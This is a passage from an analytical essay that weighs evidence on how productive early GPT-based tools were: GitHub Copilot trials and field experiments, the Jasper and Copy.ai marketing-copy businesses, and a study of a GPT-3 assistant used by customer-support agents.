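Both figures can be true, because the first is a share of the finished code and the second is a share of the suggestions. Suppose Copilot shows a developer 80 suggestions of two lines each while she writes a 100-line file. She accepts 20 of them, which make up 40 lines, and types the other 60 lines herself. Her acceptance rate is 25 per cent, but Copilot wrote 40 per cent of the file. The 60 suggestions she rejected lower the acceptance rate but don't affect Copilot's share of the file.

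The 40 per cent figure also covers only the languages where Copilot did well. ITPro gives an average of 27 per cent across all users' files, which is easily confused with the nearly identical acceptance rate. Salva admitted that GitHub couldn't easily separate real software development from people trying the tool out, though he said the 40 per cent had seemed to persist over several days of use.

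The 35 to 40 per cent share of code does not show a large gain in productivity, though Thomas Dohmke, GitHub's chief executive, called it a "mind-blowing productivity improvement". Developers in the study by Ziegler and colleagues accepted an average of 335 characters of suggested code per hour in the editor. Someone who types 200 characters a minute could enter that much in less than two minutes. So if Copilot saved a lot of time, it did so by sparing people from looking things up or working out what to write. Neither the share of code nor the acceptance rate measures that saving.

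### Two studies from before ChatGPT

*Expectation vs. Experience* (Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman, 2022) reports one of the first comparisons of programming with and without Copilot. The 24 participants were nearly all students, and most had at least two years of programming experience. The three Python tasks were editing a data file, extracting the links from a web page and drawing a graph. Each participant did one task with Copilot and a different one with IntelliSense, an older tool that completes a single word or symbol at a time. They had 20 minutes per task and could search the internet during both. The researchers varied the order of tasks and tools so that practice would not favour either tool.

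People who finished their task took an average of 9 minutes 18 seconds with Copilot and 10 minutes 23 seconds with IntelliSense. A difference that small could easily be chance in a group of this size ($p=0.53$). Five people failed their task with Copilot and two with IntelliSense, which could also be chance. The averages leave out people who never finished, so they slightly overstate Copilot's speed.

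Yet 19 of the 24 participants preferred Copilot to IntelliSense, and 23 found it more helpful. Many liked starting from a suggestion instead of an empty file, even when the suggestion was wrong. Twelve said Copilot's code was hard to understand or change, and only ten felt more confident about it than about IntelliSense's suggestions. The study is too small to rule out a useful time saving, but it shows that people can strongly prefer a coding tool without getting clearly faster, which is a reason to be cautious about every survey of Copilot users.

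In early 2022, Ziegler and colleagues emailed a survey to 17,420 preview users, asking how far they agreed with statements such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot". For the 2,047 replies they could match to four weeks of usage records, they examined which kind of Copilot use went with feeling productive.

The average respondent saw 1,872 suggestions in that time and accepted 504, or 27 per cent. After ten minutes, about three-quarters of the accepted suggestions were mostly unchanged, and just under half, or roughly one in eight of all suggestions shown, were still exactly as Copilot had written them.

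Ziegler and colleagues had expected this survival to predict whether people felt productive, but the plain acceptance rate predicted it better, with a correlation of 0.24. GitHub explained in March 2022 that developers didn't much mind reworking a suggestion if it gave them a suitable starting point, and Vaithilingam and colleagues heard the same from their participants. But the correlation accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in people's answers, which were about how productive they felt. People who like Copilot may both accept more suggestions and rate it more highly.

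The survey was also open to bias because only about one user in eight sent a usable reply, and keen users were probably more likely to respond. Salva told VentureBeat that the survey went to 17,000 developers and that more than 75 per cent reported benefits such as less mental effort on repetitive work, but that percentage can apply only to those who replied.

### Wrong and insecure suggestions

In August 2021, two months into Copilot's preview, researchers from New York University and the University of Calgary published *Asleep at the Keyboard?*. They had Copilot write code in situations where security matters, and about 40 per cent of the results contained a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. CIO Dive reported this as 40 per cent of the code that Copilot suggested, which overstates the finding, because the researchers had picked situations with a security risk and a lot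 of ordinary code has nothing for an attacker to exploit. The researchers advised programmers to stay alert and pair Copilot with tools that check for such flaws. They also had no doubt that tools like Copilot would make developers more productive.

GitHub acknowledged the problem and explained that public code contains insecure patterns, which a model trained to continue that code will reproduce.

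Chen and colleagues found something similar with ordinary mistakes. When the code in the prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, even when the prompt also told it to write correct code. The gap between what it wrote and what it could write was wider in larger models. In real files, one bug makes others more likely, so a model trained on prediction should behave this way. The result also supports the step-change claim, because Codex could write better code than its users were getting. Tuning the model to follow instructions might have closed part of that gap.

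Programmers spend some of the time that Copilot saves on checking and fixing its code. In the study by Vaithilingam and colleagues, three of the five people who failed with Copilot did so because it gave them incorrect code, which they spent a long time trying to debug. One participant couldn't fix a function they didn't fully understand, and threw all of it away. Castricato found that Copilot failed badly at a standard type of algorithm unless he spelled out the steps in comments.

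Security flaws are harder to subtract from the time saved, because they may cause no harm for months and then cause a lot. None of the experiments on speed counted them.

### The randomized trial of 2022

GitHub and Microsoft's own trial produced the best-known figure for Copilot. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, hired 95 freelance programmers through Upwork and randomly assigned 45 to use Copilot and 50 to work without it. The trial ran from 15 May to 20 June 2022, just before Copilot went on sale. The participants had six years of experience on average, and most were between 25 and 34 and lived in India or Pakistan.

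Everyone had to write the same toy web server in JavaScript, which would read a request for a page as text and return the correct response without handling real network traffic. Participants could see the 12 tests their program had to pass, and both groups could search the internet. The clock ran from when they received the starting files until they submitted a version that passed. Anyone who finished within half an hour earned $160, and the pay fell in stages to $20 for those who needed more than two and a half hours.

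Thirty-five people in each group finished the task. The Copilot group was slightly smaller, so a larger share of it finished, but that difference could be chance. Those who finished took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without, a reduction of 55.8 per cent. With so few people, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 89 per cent. Four people without Copilot took over 300 minutes, but leaving them out didn't change the conclusion.

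Because participants were randomly assigned, Copilot probably caused the difference, but the result may not extend to other work. Public code contains many simple web servers, so Codex had many examples to learn from. The participants started from almost nothing, whereas most professional work involves changing a large body of code that somebody else wrote. They also had good reason to stop as soon as the tests passed. Peng and colleagues didn't examine code quality, and they point out that security and performance could change the practical benefit. Copilot saved about 90 minutes on average, so a flaw that later took two hours to find and fix would more than cancel the gain.

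The tasks probably explain much of the difference from the earlier lab study, where people finished in about ten minutes and Copilot's advantage was around a tenth. Copilot can save less time on a short script, and one bad suggestion can use up most of a 20-minute limit.

Afterwards, Peng and colleagues asked both groups how much Copilot had improved their productivity, or would have improved it. Both groups guessed 35 per cent on average, although the group without Copilot had only watched a one-minute video about it. The people who had used Copilot therefore underestimated its effect on this task. These answers make the GitHub survey look even weaker as a measure of time saved.

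This result was public in outline before ChatGPT. In June 2022, Salva told VentureBeat that preliminary data showed people finishing in "roughly half the time", and on 7 September GitHub's *Research* (2022) presented the company's surveys and experiments on Copilot. The full paper followed in February 2023. Someone following the subject in November 2022 could therefore have known that a tool without chat had roughly halved the time for one programming task. They could also have known about the security findings and the lab study that found no clear time saving, but not about any randomized experiment on programmers doing their normal jobs.

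### Field experiments at three companies

That evidence came from *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), which analysed data from Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company had given Copilot to some randomly chosen developers before others. The main measure was the number of pull requests a developer completed each week. A pull request is a batch of changes, such as a new feature, that a developer submits for colleagues to review and add to the shared code.

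Many of the developers offered Copilot didn't take it up, so a simple comparison of the two groups would understate what it did for those who used it. The usual correction is

$$\text{effect on adopters}=\frac{\text{difference in output between the groups}}{\text{difference in the share who adopted Copilot}}.$$

If developers who were offered Copilot completed 11 per cent more pull requests than those without an offer, and their adoption rate was 42 percentage points higher, the effect on each adopter would be $0.11/0.42$, or about 26 per cent. This assumes that the offer made no difference to people who ignored it. Cui and colleagues used a version of this calculation that gives more weight to weeks in which adoption differed most between the groups.

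| Company | Developers | Experiment ran | Extra pull requests for adopters | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | September 2022 to April 2023 | 27.4% | 12.9 |
| Accenture | 320 | July to December 2023 | 17.9% | 18.7 |
| Electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | September to October 2023 | 54.0% | 42.6 |
| All three | 4,867 | | 26.1% | 10.3 |

The total is lower than the sum of the rows because Cui and colleagues excluded some people from the analysis. They dropped 225 people at Microsoft, most of whom turned out not to be software developers, according to their appendix.

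The estimated gain of 26 per cent has a standard error of 10.3 points, so the true gain could plausibly be anything from about 6 to 46 per cent. Developers at Microsoft had been completing fewer than one pull request a week on average, so a gain of 27 per cent comes to about one extra a month. A simpler analysis, which followed adopters over time without using the random assignment, found a gain of only 6 per cent. Cui and colleagues rightly trust the randomized estimate more, because people who choose to adopt a tool may differ from those who don't. Still, the gap between the two estimates makes the 26 per cent figure look less certain than the decimal places in the published result suggest.

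Accenture also ran a second experiment but abandoned it after layoffs affected 42 per cent of the participants. The results pointed to fewer pull requests with Copilot, but with a very large margin of error. Including them lowers Cui and colleagues' estimate of the combined gain to 21 per cent.

The evidence on quality was mixed. After developers at Microsoft adopted Copilot, reviewers approved a larger share of the pull requests they looked at. At Accenture, attempts to turn the code into a working program succeeded about 17 per cent less often, possibly because developers were accepting suggestions and running them to see what happened.

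Hardly any of the evidence for the 26 per cent figure comes from before ChatGPT. Microsoft started its experiment nearly three months before ChatGPT came out, but only 8.5 per cent of the developers it chose signed up in the first two weeks. Take-up reached 42.5 per cent after two reminder emails in the second half of February 2023. The method gives most weight to the weeks after those emails, and Microsoft's data carry about 64 per cent of the weight in the combined figure. The other two experiments took place entirely in 2023.

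Copilot itself may also have changed by then. GitHub announced a better model for it on 14 February 2023, the day before Microsoft's first reminder, in a post that *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023) cites. Developers without Copilot could have been asking ChatGPT for help by then, which would make the measured gain too small. Microsoft ended the experiment early because so many of those developers wanted Copilot.

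For the question of chat tuning, the kind of tool developers used matters more than when they used it. Cui and colleagues describe the Copilot in these experiments as an autocomplete tool built into the editor. If the estimate is roughly right, code completion was enough to make professional developers noticeably more productive, without a chat interface.

### Did Copilot become more useful over time?

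The Copilot studies provide much better evidence that Copilot saved programmers time than that the saving grew. Peng and colleagues ran their trial once and didn't repeat it with an earlier or later version. They found a saving of more than half, compared with about a tenth in the lab study, but the two studies used different tasks and different people, so the difference doesn't show that Copilot improved between them.

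Ziegler and colleagues report that IntelliCode Compose, an earlier Microsoft tool that also suggested code from a language model, had an acceptance rate of 10 per cent in live trials, against 27 per cent for Copilot. The difference may well reflect a better model, but they warn that it could also come from differences in what the tools offered or in their interfaces, and that a company could raise its acceptance rate without helping anyone. It could, for instance, split each suggestion in two and show the halves one after the other, so that a developer who wanted the whole suggestion would accept twice.

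Some evidence also suggests that people got more out of Copilot with practice. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) reports that users accepted a growing share of suggestions over their first months, and that the rise had not levelled off after six months. Cui and colleagues saw hints of growing gains in their simpler analysis, but the randomized data were too noisy to confirm them. Such learning could happen without any change to the model, and it would support the view that usefulness rose gradually. The evidence is modest, however, because a higher acceptance rate may instead mean that people check suggestions less carefully.

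### What evidence from 2025 and 2026 changes

Before the field experiments, most randomized evidence on Copilot came from short, self-contained tasks. Judging by the 2025 results, the 2022 trial seems to have measured the upper end of what Copilot could do, on a task that suited it. Between 30 and 40 per cent of developers at the companies in the field experiments never tried Copilot, even though access was free and they only had to install an extension. Applying a result such as "56 per cent faster" to every programmer in 2022 would therefore greatly overstate Copilot's effect.

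Later studies differ on who benefits. In the 2022 trial, less experienced programmers seemed to gain more, although that result was borderline. Cui and colleagues also found larger gains among Microsoft's newer and more junior staff. But *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, describes a study by Song and colleagues of open-source projects on GitHub, in which core developers, who know a project well, gained more than occasional contributors. The projects that adopted Copilot received 5.9 per cent more code contributions and spent 8 per cent more time on coordination. The study of the preview that drew on interviews at Microsoft concludes that AI assistance makes experienced developers less productive, because it leaves them with more code to maintain and more shortcuts to fix later.

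These findings need not contradict each other. If Copilot helps newer developers submit more code, someone has to review and maintain it, often a senior colleague. Pull requests would then rise while senior developers had less time for their own work. Neither open-source study assigned Copilot at random, so they are weaker evidence of cause and effect than the company experiments. But they cover the added review and maintenance work, which the number of pull requests leaves out and which would make the net gain smaller than 26 per cent.

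The largest study from 2026 isn't randomized either. In *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) followed 16,223 engineers at Microsoft, their own employer, for 43 weeks. Engineers completed an estimated 40.5 per cent more pull requests in weeks of heaviest Copilot use than in weeks without it. The study compared each engineer's weeks only with that same engineer's other weeks and adjusted for time spent coding, so the result isn't just due to better engineers using Copilot more, or to engineers using it more in busy weeks. But engineers may use Copilot most when the work suits it, and that work might have gone quickly anyway. The 40.5 per cent also compares the heaviest use with no use, while the 26 per cent is an average over everyone who adopted Copilot, so the two figures don't show that its benefit grew by half after 2023.

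## Jasper and Copy.ai: marketing copy written with GPT-3

Copilot could use a programmer's half-written file as its prompt. Someone who needs an advertisement often has only a product to describe, which gives a base model little text to continue. Jasper and Copy.ai sold marketers software that supplied the rest of the prompt.

Jasper's three founders had a marketing software company that stopped growing in 2020. According to Contrary Research, they laid off half the team that October, started experimenting with GPT-3, and in January 2021 launched a tool for writing Facebook and Google ads. In Asplund's interview *Chris Lu, co-founder of Copy.ai, on the future of generative AI*, Lu says he and Paul Yacoubian built about five prototypes in a month, and the one for marketing copy caught on. OpenAI limited what developers could do with GPT-3 at the time, but it allowed short texts like these.

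### From a product description to a prompt

Dave Rogenmoser, Jasper's chief executive, wrote its first prompts himself. In Gradient Dissent's *Jasper AI's Dave Rogenmoser & Saad Ansari*, a podcast interview from 7 November 2022, he recalls asking GPT-3 to write a blog post and getting his request repeated over and over. Including examples in the prompt worked much better, and he chose ads he knew had sold well on Facebook.

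Jasper put prompts like these behind simple forms called templates. Sacra's *Jasper*, a profile by an investment research firm, counts more than 50. A customer picks a template, describes the product, adds a few keywords and a tone, and gets several versions to choose from. Suppose she sells water bottles. Behind the form, the software might assemble a prompt like this invented one:

```
Product: Headphones that block out office noise
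Tone: friendly
Ad: Your colleagues are lovely but loud.
Put these on and finish your report before lunch.
```

Product: Meal kits for people who hate shopping
Tone: confident
Ad: Dinner is in the box. The supermarket can wait.

Product: Steel bottle, keeps drinks cold for 24 hours
Tone: playful
Ad:
```

After two examples of the pattern, the most likely continuation is a playful ad for the bottle. The customer typed only the description and the tone. Some templates also followed an advertising formula. In The Decoder's *Jasper is an AI copywriting tool that launched before ChatGPT*, the reviewer used one for blog posts that catch the reader's attention, build interest and desire, and end with a call to action.

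The versions differ because the software picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how much. If the model gives token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, the chance of picking it is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Rogenmoser imagined two ways to get customers to copy 10 per cent more of Jasper's paragraphs. His engineers could spend a month and a half building a new model, or somebody could spend six minutes lowering the temperature setting from 0.7 to 0.4. A lower temperature makes the most likely tokens even more likely, so the text varies less. He told Kaul, in *Dave Rogenmoser, CEO and co-founder of Jasper, on the generative AI opportunity*, that prompts and settings could account for perhaps 20 to 30 per cent of output quality, but he didn't say how he measured quality.

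### Tuning on what customers kept

Copy.ai launched on GPT-3 as OpenAI supplied it. By the time Lu spoke to Asplund, soon after OpenAI's 2022 price cut, the company was running 20 or 30 fine-tuned models. Its software recorded whether customers copied or saved a piece of text, and Copy.ai trained new models on the text they kept. Jasper did much the same.

This resembles part of how OpenAI trained text-davinci-002. Marketing companies were therefore already tuning GPT-3 to people's preferences, one kind of text at a time and without dialogue.

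The gains were uneven. Rogenmoser told Kaul that fine-tuning "doesn't always work". Jasper also ran A/B tests on nearly every new model from OpenAI, and some models did worse across the board, so any rise in usefulness during these years did not come with every release.

Customers didn't always choose the better writing, either. Saad Ansari, Jasper's director of AI, expected one model to win a test, but customers much preferred a wordier one whose writing he thought an English teacher would have marked down. He concluded that customers wanted plenty of text that they could then cut.

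Users also wanted longer pieces. Jasper added an editor that looked like Google Docs, and blog posts became the main use for 60 or 70 per cent of its users. Rogenmoser said nobody could get a good post with one click. He would ask for ten ideas, then ten titles, then an outline, and ask for another outline if he didn't like the first. In effect, he was working with the model over several turns, using menus and buttons instead of the typed requests that ChatGPT's users would later make.

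The editor's base model tended to continue any pattern in its input. If a customer misspelled a word in the introduction, Jasper misspelled it throughout, and a phrase that appeared twice might keep recurring. Jasper also made factual errors that were easy to miss. Asked about the 2021 Super Bowl, it gave the right teams, score, date and place but named the loser as the winner. Ten months after OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API, Rogenmoser listed factual errors and trouble following instructions among customers' biggest complaints. Some of Jasper's models may have predated that change, since he said he didn't know when anyone had last compared a new model with an old fine-tuned one.

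### Revenue

Most of the published revenue figures come from Sacra, which says it relies on publicly available information. Kaul's *Jasper* puts Jasper's run rate at $42.5 million after its first 12 months, and Asplund's *AI writing goes enterprise* puts it at $72 million by November 2022. Rogenmoser gave a lower figure of $35 million for the end of 2021. Maginative's *Jasper Appoints New CEO and Cuts Internal Valuation as AI Growth Slows* reports that the run rate doubled to $80 million in 2022, which is roughly consistent with either starting figure.

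Copy.ai's numbers are easier to check because its founders posted them on Twitter. The newsletter Take Off reports $1.2 million after seven months. Another newsletter, The Day 1 Lab, quotes the company's own October 2022 figure of $10.8 million, slightly above the $10 million in Sacra's *Copy.ai*.

| Company | Date | Run rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jasper | End of 2021 | $35 million | Gradient Dissent |
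| Jasper | After 12 months | $42.5 million | Kaul |
| Jasper | November 2022 | $72 million | Asplund |
| Jasper | 2022 | $80 million | Maginative |
| Copy.ai | Spring 2021 | $1.2 million | Take Off |
| Copy.ai | October 2022 | $10 million | Sacra |
| Copy.ai | October 2022 | $10.8 million | The Day 1 Lab |

Jasper's $72 million is plausible. CDP Institute's *Jasper Raises $125 Million for AI-Based Content Generation* reports 70,000 paying customers in October 2022. To reach $72 million a year, they would have had to pay about $86 each a month, and Maginative reports that most paid $80. Contrary Research reports a peak of 120,000 customers in that same October. At $80 a month each, they would have brought in $115 million a year, so that count probably includes people who weren't paying separately.

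Jasper's percentage growth was slowing before ChatGPT. Kaul puts it at 30 per cent a month in the first year. Jasper then grew from $42.5 million to $72 million by November 2022, which is only about 5 per cent a month, or 7 per cent from Rogenmoser's lower starting figure. Its growth in dollars was much steadier, at between $35 million and $42.5 million in the first year and between $30 million and $37 million over roughly the next ten months. Copy.ai was much smaller, and its growth was speeding up. Its run rate rose from about $2 million to $10 million in 14 months, and Sacra puts its growth at about 20 per cent a month from July 2022.

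Investors expected much more. In October 2022 Jasper raised $125 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion (Rogenmoser, *Jasper Announces $125M Series A Funding Round, Bringing Total Valuation to $1.5B*, 2022; SiliconANGLE, *Jasper raises $125M in early-stage funding for its AI-powered content creation smarts*, 2022). The valuation was about 20 times Jasper's yearly revenue, compared with an average of 7 times for listed sales and marketing software companies, according to Sacra.

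### Margins and customers

Sacra estimates that both companies had a gross margin of about 60 per cent after direct costs such as OpenAI's fees. In his interview with Lu, Asplund put OpenAI's charge at $16 for 100,000 words and Copy.ai's price at about $99. The $16 matches the price of a fine-tuned Davinci model, which Sacra says cost six times as much as the standard one after the price cut. The $16 excludes the cost of the prompt, which could be far longer than the ad. Lu called the margins "pretty solid" but didn't confirm a number.

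From November 2021, customers could have signed up for the API themselves and paid a fraction of Jasper's price. Many paid for Jasper anyway, which suggests that they valued its templates and editor highly or didn't know they could use the API directly.

Rogenmoser described Jasper's customers as marketing teams, freelancers and people who did all the marketing at a small firm. According to Sacra, both companies started out selling to freelancers who weren't native English speakers and who resold the text at a markup on sites such as Upwork and Fiverr. Lu doubted that resellers were important to Copy.ai's growth, though he said demand was stronger abroad and among people who found writing in English hard. Rogenmoser credited Jasper's growth to a community of marketers the founders already knew.

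### What the revenue proves about usefulness

Tens of thousands of people paid around $80 a month, which they wouldn't have done for text they threw away. Their payments are good evidence that GPT-3 was useful for work people would pay for in 2021 and 2022, on a larger scale than AI Dungeon's subscriptions could show. But we can't tell from the payments how much time anyone saved or whether the ads increased sales.

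Some customers bought out of excitement. Two months after launch, Jasper added just over $3 million to its run rate in three days when it released a new product. Those buyers had hardly had time to find out whether it helped them. Renewal rates would be better evidence of usefulness, but a run rate doesn't include them.

A marketer can also gain from text that is of little use to anyone else. Contrary Research quotes a Jasper customer whose pages about cities and regions needed rewriting every three to six months because Google might otherwise penalise them as stale. Rogenmoser pointed out that only ten results fit on Google's first page, so if Jasper moves one company's post into the top ten, another post drops out. Companies may then all pay for more text just to keep their places, which would raise revenue without helping readers.

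Customers' opinions weren't very reliable either. Rogenmoser recalled that users sometimes complained that a template had suddenly got worse, and sometimes thanked him for improving one, when as far as he knew nobody had changed it.

Jasper's A/B tests were controlled, but they compared one version of Jasper with another and counted things like copying to the clipboard. They couldn't show whether marketers did better with Jasper than without it, a comparison the Copilot trial made for programmers. Marketing would suit such a test well, because advertisers routinely show two ads to different people and count the clicks. Showing people either Jasper's ads or human-written ones at random, and recording how long each ad took to produce, would have measured the gain per use directly.

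### After November 2022

Rogenmoser learned about ChatGPT from a post in the Slack channel that Jasper shared with OpenAI. The Information's *The Best Little Unicorn in Texas* (2022) reports that he arranged a call with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to ask what the company was planning. By Rogenmoser's account, Altman said that ChatGPT wouldn't stay free forever and that he saw it as more of an interface upgrade than a technological revolution. Jasper released its own chatbot, Jasper Chat, in December. In its announcement, Jasper promised that customers could skip much of the work of learning to write prompts.

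According to Asplund, individuals and small businesses then replaced subscriptions of about $50 a month with ChatGPT, which was free or cost $20, and revenue at both companies levelled off or fell. Jasper didn't expect this at first, and in January 2023 it told investors to expect a run rate of $140 million by the end of the year. (Contrary Research dates that target to the end of 2022, which must be a slip.) Mascarenhas (2023), citing unnamed sources, reported in *Sources* that Jasper had cut the forecast by more than 30 per cent by the summer. The new forecast could have been nearly $98 million, well above the $80 million of 2022, so the cut alone doesn't show that revenue fell.

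Jasper laid off staff in July 2023. In *A difficult decision today to set Jasper up for the future*, Rogenmoser (2023) mentioned "an explosion of consumer AI tools" and said the company would focus on marketing teams at mid-size and large firms. In September, Jasper cut its internal valuation by 20 per cent and Rogenmoser stepped down as chief executive. The company still sells to marketing departments (Jasper, 2026). Copy.ai moved into automating sales and marketing work. Fullcast, a sales software company, bought it in October 2025, according to AgentWiki's *Copy.ai*, a weak source.

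### More useful, or just cheaper?

The loss of customers to ChatGPT supports the step-change claim if they left because it was more useful, but they may have left because it gave them similar text for less money, which would mostly show how quickly a free product can undercut a paid one.

Jasper Chat helps to separate these explanations, because it let Jasper's customers make requests in conversation within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, yet the company still missed its growth targets in 2023. The obvious remaining difference was price. The Decoder's reviewer thought Jasper wasn't different enough from ChatGPT to justify $49 a month. By then, however, paying ChatGPT users also had GPT-4, a stronger model, so ChatGPT may have been both cheaper and better. Notion, Grammarly, Microsoft Word and Google Docs were also adding writing tools, which makes it hard to attribute all of Jasper's losses to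 ChatGPT.

Price seems the better explanation for marketing copy, but chat tuning probably helped make the cheaper product a real substitute. A free version of the 2020 base model would have repeated a marketer's request back to her, as it did to Rogenmoser, and she would still have needed a template. But Jasper could use OpenAI's instruction-tuned models too. Crediting the dialogue training in particular would require evidence that ChatGPT wrote better copy, or was easier to use, than text-davinci-003 with one of Jasper's templates.

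## A GPT-based assistant for customer-support agents, 2020 to 2021

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) compared customer-support staff with and without a GPT-3 tool, using records from a large American software company that began giving the tool to its workers in 2020. It found that workers with the tool solved about 15 per cent more customer problems an hour. Nobody made a similar comparison for marketers using Jasper.

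The company sells business software to small and medium-sized firms. The researchers don't name it, although a prompt in their appendix mentions Intuit's customer support. Its human support agents answer typed questions from owners of small American businesses. Nearly nine in ten agents work outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines. Chats averaged about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time working out what was wrong.

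### How the assistant worked

The assistant used the conversation so far to suggest replies that only the agent could see. The agent could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. The assistant also offered links to the company's internal technical documents.

Suppose a customer writes that she can't track her employees' hours during business trips. If she mentioned earlier that she has the premium version, the feature should work, and the agent needs to find the fault. If she has the standard version, she needs to upgrade. A useful suggestion depends on the whole conversation, not just her last message. When the software had too little training data on a subject, it suggested nothing. Even on normal days, 30 to 40 per cent of chats had no suggestions.

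The first drafts of the study refer only to a recent version of GPT. In a draft dated 18 November 2024, Brynjolfsson and colleagues identify the model as GPT-3. A separate company, which sells AI software for customer support, tuned it in two ways:

- It fine-tuned GPT-3 on a large set of past support chats, each labelled with results such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took. Chats by the company's best agents got extra weight. Good agents tend to ask more questions before they propose a solution, for example, which takes longer at first but avoids solving the wrong problem. Habits like this are hard to write down as rules, but a model can pick them up from enough examples.
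- It then trained the model towards replies that showed empathy, pointed to the right documents and avoided unprofessional language. The researchers call this process "similar in spirit" to the one in the InstructGPT paper. They don't say whether it included a reward model or reinforcement learning, so it may not have been RLHF.

The results may not be due entirely to GPT-3. In the November 2023 version of the working paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the product as combining GPT with additional machine-learning algorithms.

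### A slow rollout and what it made possible

The company ran a seven-week pilot with about 50 agents in August 2020, two months after OpenAI opened its API. It chose roughly half of them at random to get the tool. On average, 5 per cent of a team's active agents had access in October, and 70 per cent had it by January 2021. Most of the agents who got the tool started using it between November 2020 and February 2021.

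The rollout took months because each agent first had to attend a three-hour online session, and only two people ran the sessions, alongside their other work. The company also capped the number of users, since the technology was expensive and fairly untested. Managers sent members of the same team to different sessions so that customers wouldn't have to wait. This meant that people doing the same job in the same office got the tool at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who didn't yet.

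Take two invented agents, Ana and Ben. Ana gets the tool in November and Ben in February. Between October and December, Ana goes from solving 2.0 problems an hour to 2.5, while Ben goes from 1.9 to 2.1 without the tool. Ben's improvement of 0.2 is an estimate of what two more months of practice and an easier month would have done for Ana anyway. Subtracting it from her improvement of 0.5 leaves 0.3 as the effect of the tool. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. To apply it to everyone at once, Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted the equation

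$$y_{it}=\delta_t+\alpha_i+\beta\,AI_{it}+\gamma X_{it}+\varepsilon_{it}.$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the number of problems agent $i$ solved per hour in month $t$. The term $\delta_t$ covers anything that affected all agents that month, such as tax season. The agent's usual rate is $\alpha_i$, and $X_{it}$ is their months in the job. $AI_{it}$ is 1 if the agent has the tool and 0 otherwise, so $\beta$ is the effect of having it. The last term is whatever the others don't explain.

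The method assumes that agents with and without the tool would otherwise have improved at the same pace. That could be wrong, because managers decided who got the tool first. Agents who later got it were already solving 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never did. Adjusting for each agent's experience and usual productivity reduced the estimated effect from 0.47 extra problems an hour to 0.30.

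Other versions of the method gave estimates from 0.22 to 0.58, or 11 to 29 per cent of the starting rate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used the date when the first person on an agent's team got access, which depends less on managers' opinions of individual agents, and found an effect of 0.55. All these estimates are clearly positive, but the 15 per cent figure is less precise than it looks and could well be too low.

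The researchers couldn't find out which agents had been in the pilot's control group, so they compared the 22 agents who got the tool with everyone who didn't yet have it. This loses most of the advantage of random assignment, which should have made the pilot the most reliable evidence. Those 22 agents solved about 10 per cent more problems an hour, but with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 19 per cent.

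### What 15 per cent means for one agent

Before getting the tool, agents solved an average of 1.97 problems an hour. An increase of 0.30 brings that to 2.27, a gain of 15.2 per cent. In an eight-hour shift, an average agent would go from just under 16 solved problems to just over 18, or about 12 more in a five-day week.

News reports in 2023 gave the gain as 14 per cent. The effect was the same 0.30, but the first version of the study divided it by 2.18, the average for the whole sample, including agents who already had the tool.

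The tool mostly made agents faster at problems they could already solve. Agents had averaged 2.4 chats an hour, and with the tool they handled about 0.37 more. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, from an average of 43 minutes, and agents handled more of them at the same time. They must often have had two chats open at once even before the tool, because 43-minute chats taken one after another would come to only 1.4 an hour. The share of problems they solved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82 per cent, which could be chance, and customers' satisfaction scores didn't change.

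The study covers 5,172 agents and three million chats, but only 1,636 of the agents ever had the tool. The company's subcontractors didn't always record whether a problem had been solved, so the estimate of 15 per cent uses data from only about 2,160 agents. The results for chat length use data from about 3,630.

Agents followed 38 per cent of the suggestions they saw, either by sending them or by typing something very similar. The fifth of agents who followed the most suggestions in their first month gained close to 25 per cent, and the fifth who followed the fewest gained about 10 per cent. This may mean the suggestions helped, but agents with more to gain may also have been more willing to follow them.

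### Novices gained most and the best agents almost nothing

The researchers ranked agents by speed, problems solved and customer satisfaction in the months before they got the tool, and separately grouped them by time in the job.

| Skill before the tool | Extra problems solved per hour | Time in the job | Extra problems solved per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.53 | Under 1 month | 0.71 |
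| Second fifth | 0.32 | 1–2 months | 0.39 |
| Middle fifth | 0.30 | 3–6 months | 0.36 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.26 | 7–12 months | 0.34 |
| Highest fifth | 0.02 | Over 12 months | 0.03 |

The gain was 36 per cent for the lowest-skilled fifth of agents. After two months, agents who had the tool from their first day solved 2.5 problems an hour, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach. This fits the way the supplier trained the model. If its suggestions resembled what the best agents would write, beginners could learn a lot from them, while the best agents could learn very little.

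The best agents also solved a slightly smaller share of customers' problems, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. The suggestions may have distracted them, or they may have accepted an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. They followed more suggestions over time despite the lower quality of their work. The supplier relied on their chats to train later versions of the model, so the lower quality could eventually have made its suggestions worse, but there was no sign of this in the data, which covered a limited period.

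Changes in what agents wrote are consistent with this. The researchers used a language model to score how similar the least skilled agents' messages were to the most skilled agents', on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. The score rose from 0.55 to 0.61 among agents with the tool and stayed level among those without it. The less skilled agents changed their writing more. The topics customers raised may also have changed, so the researchers treat this result as only suggestive.

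### Learning and staff turnover

The supplier's system occasionally failed for a few minutes or hours, which let researchers see whether agents had learned from the tool or merely copied its suggestions. During these outages, agents who had used the tool still finished chats 15 to 25 per cent faster than before they had it. The benefit was small after one month with the tool and larger after three. Agents who had mostly ignored the suggestions showed no such improvement.

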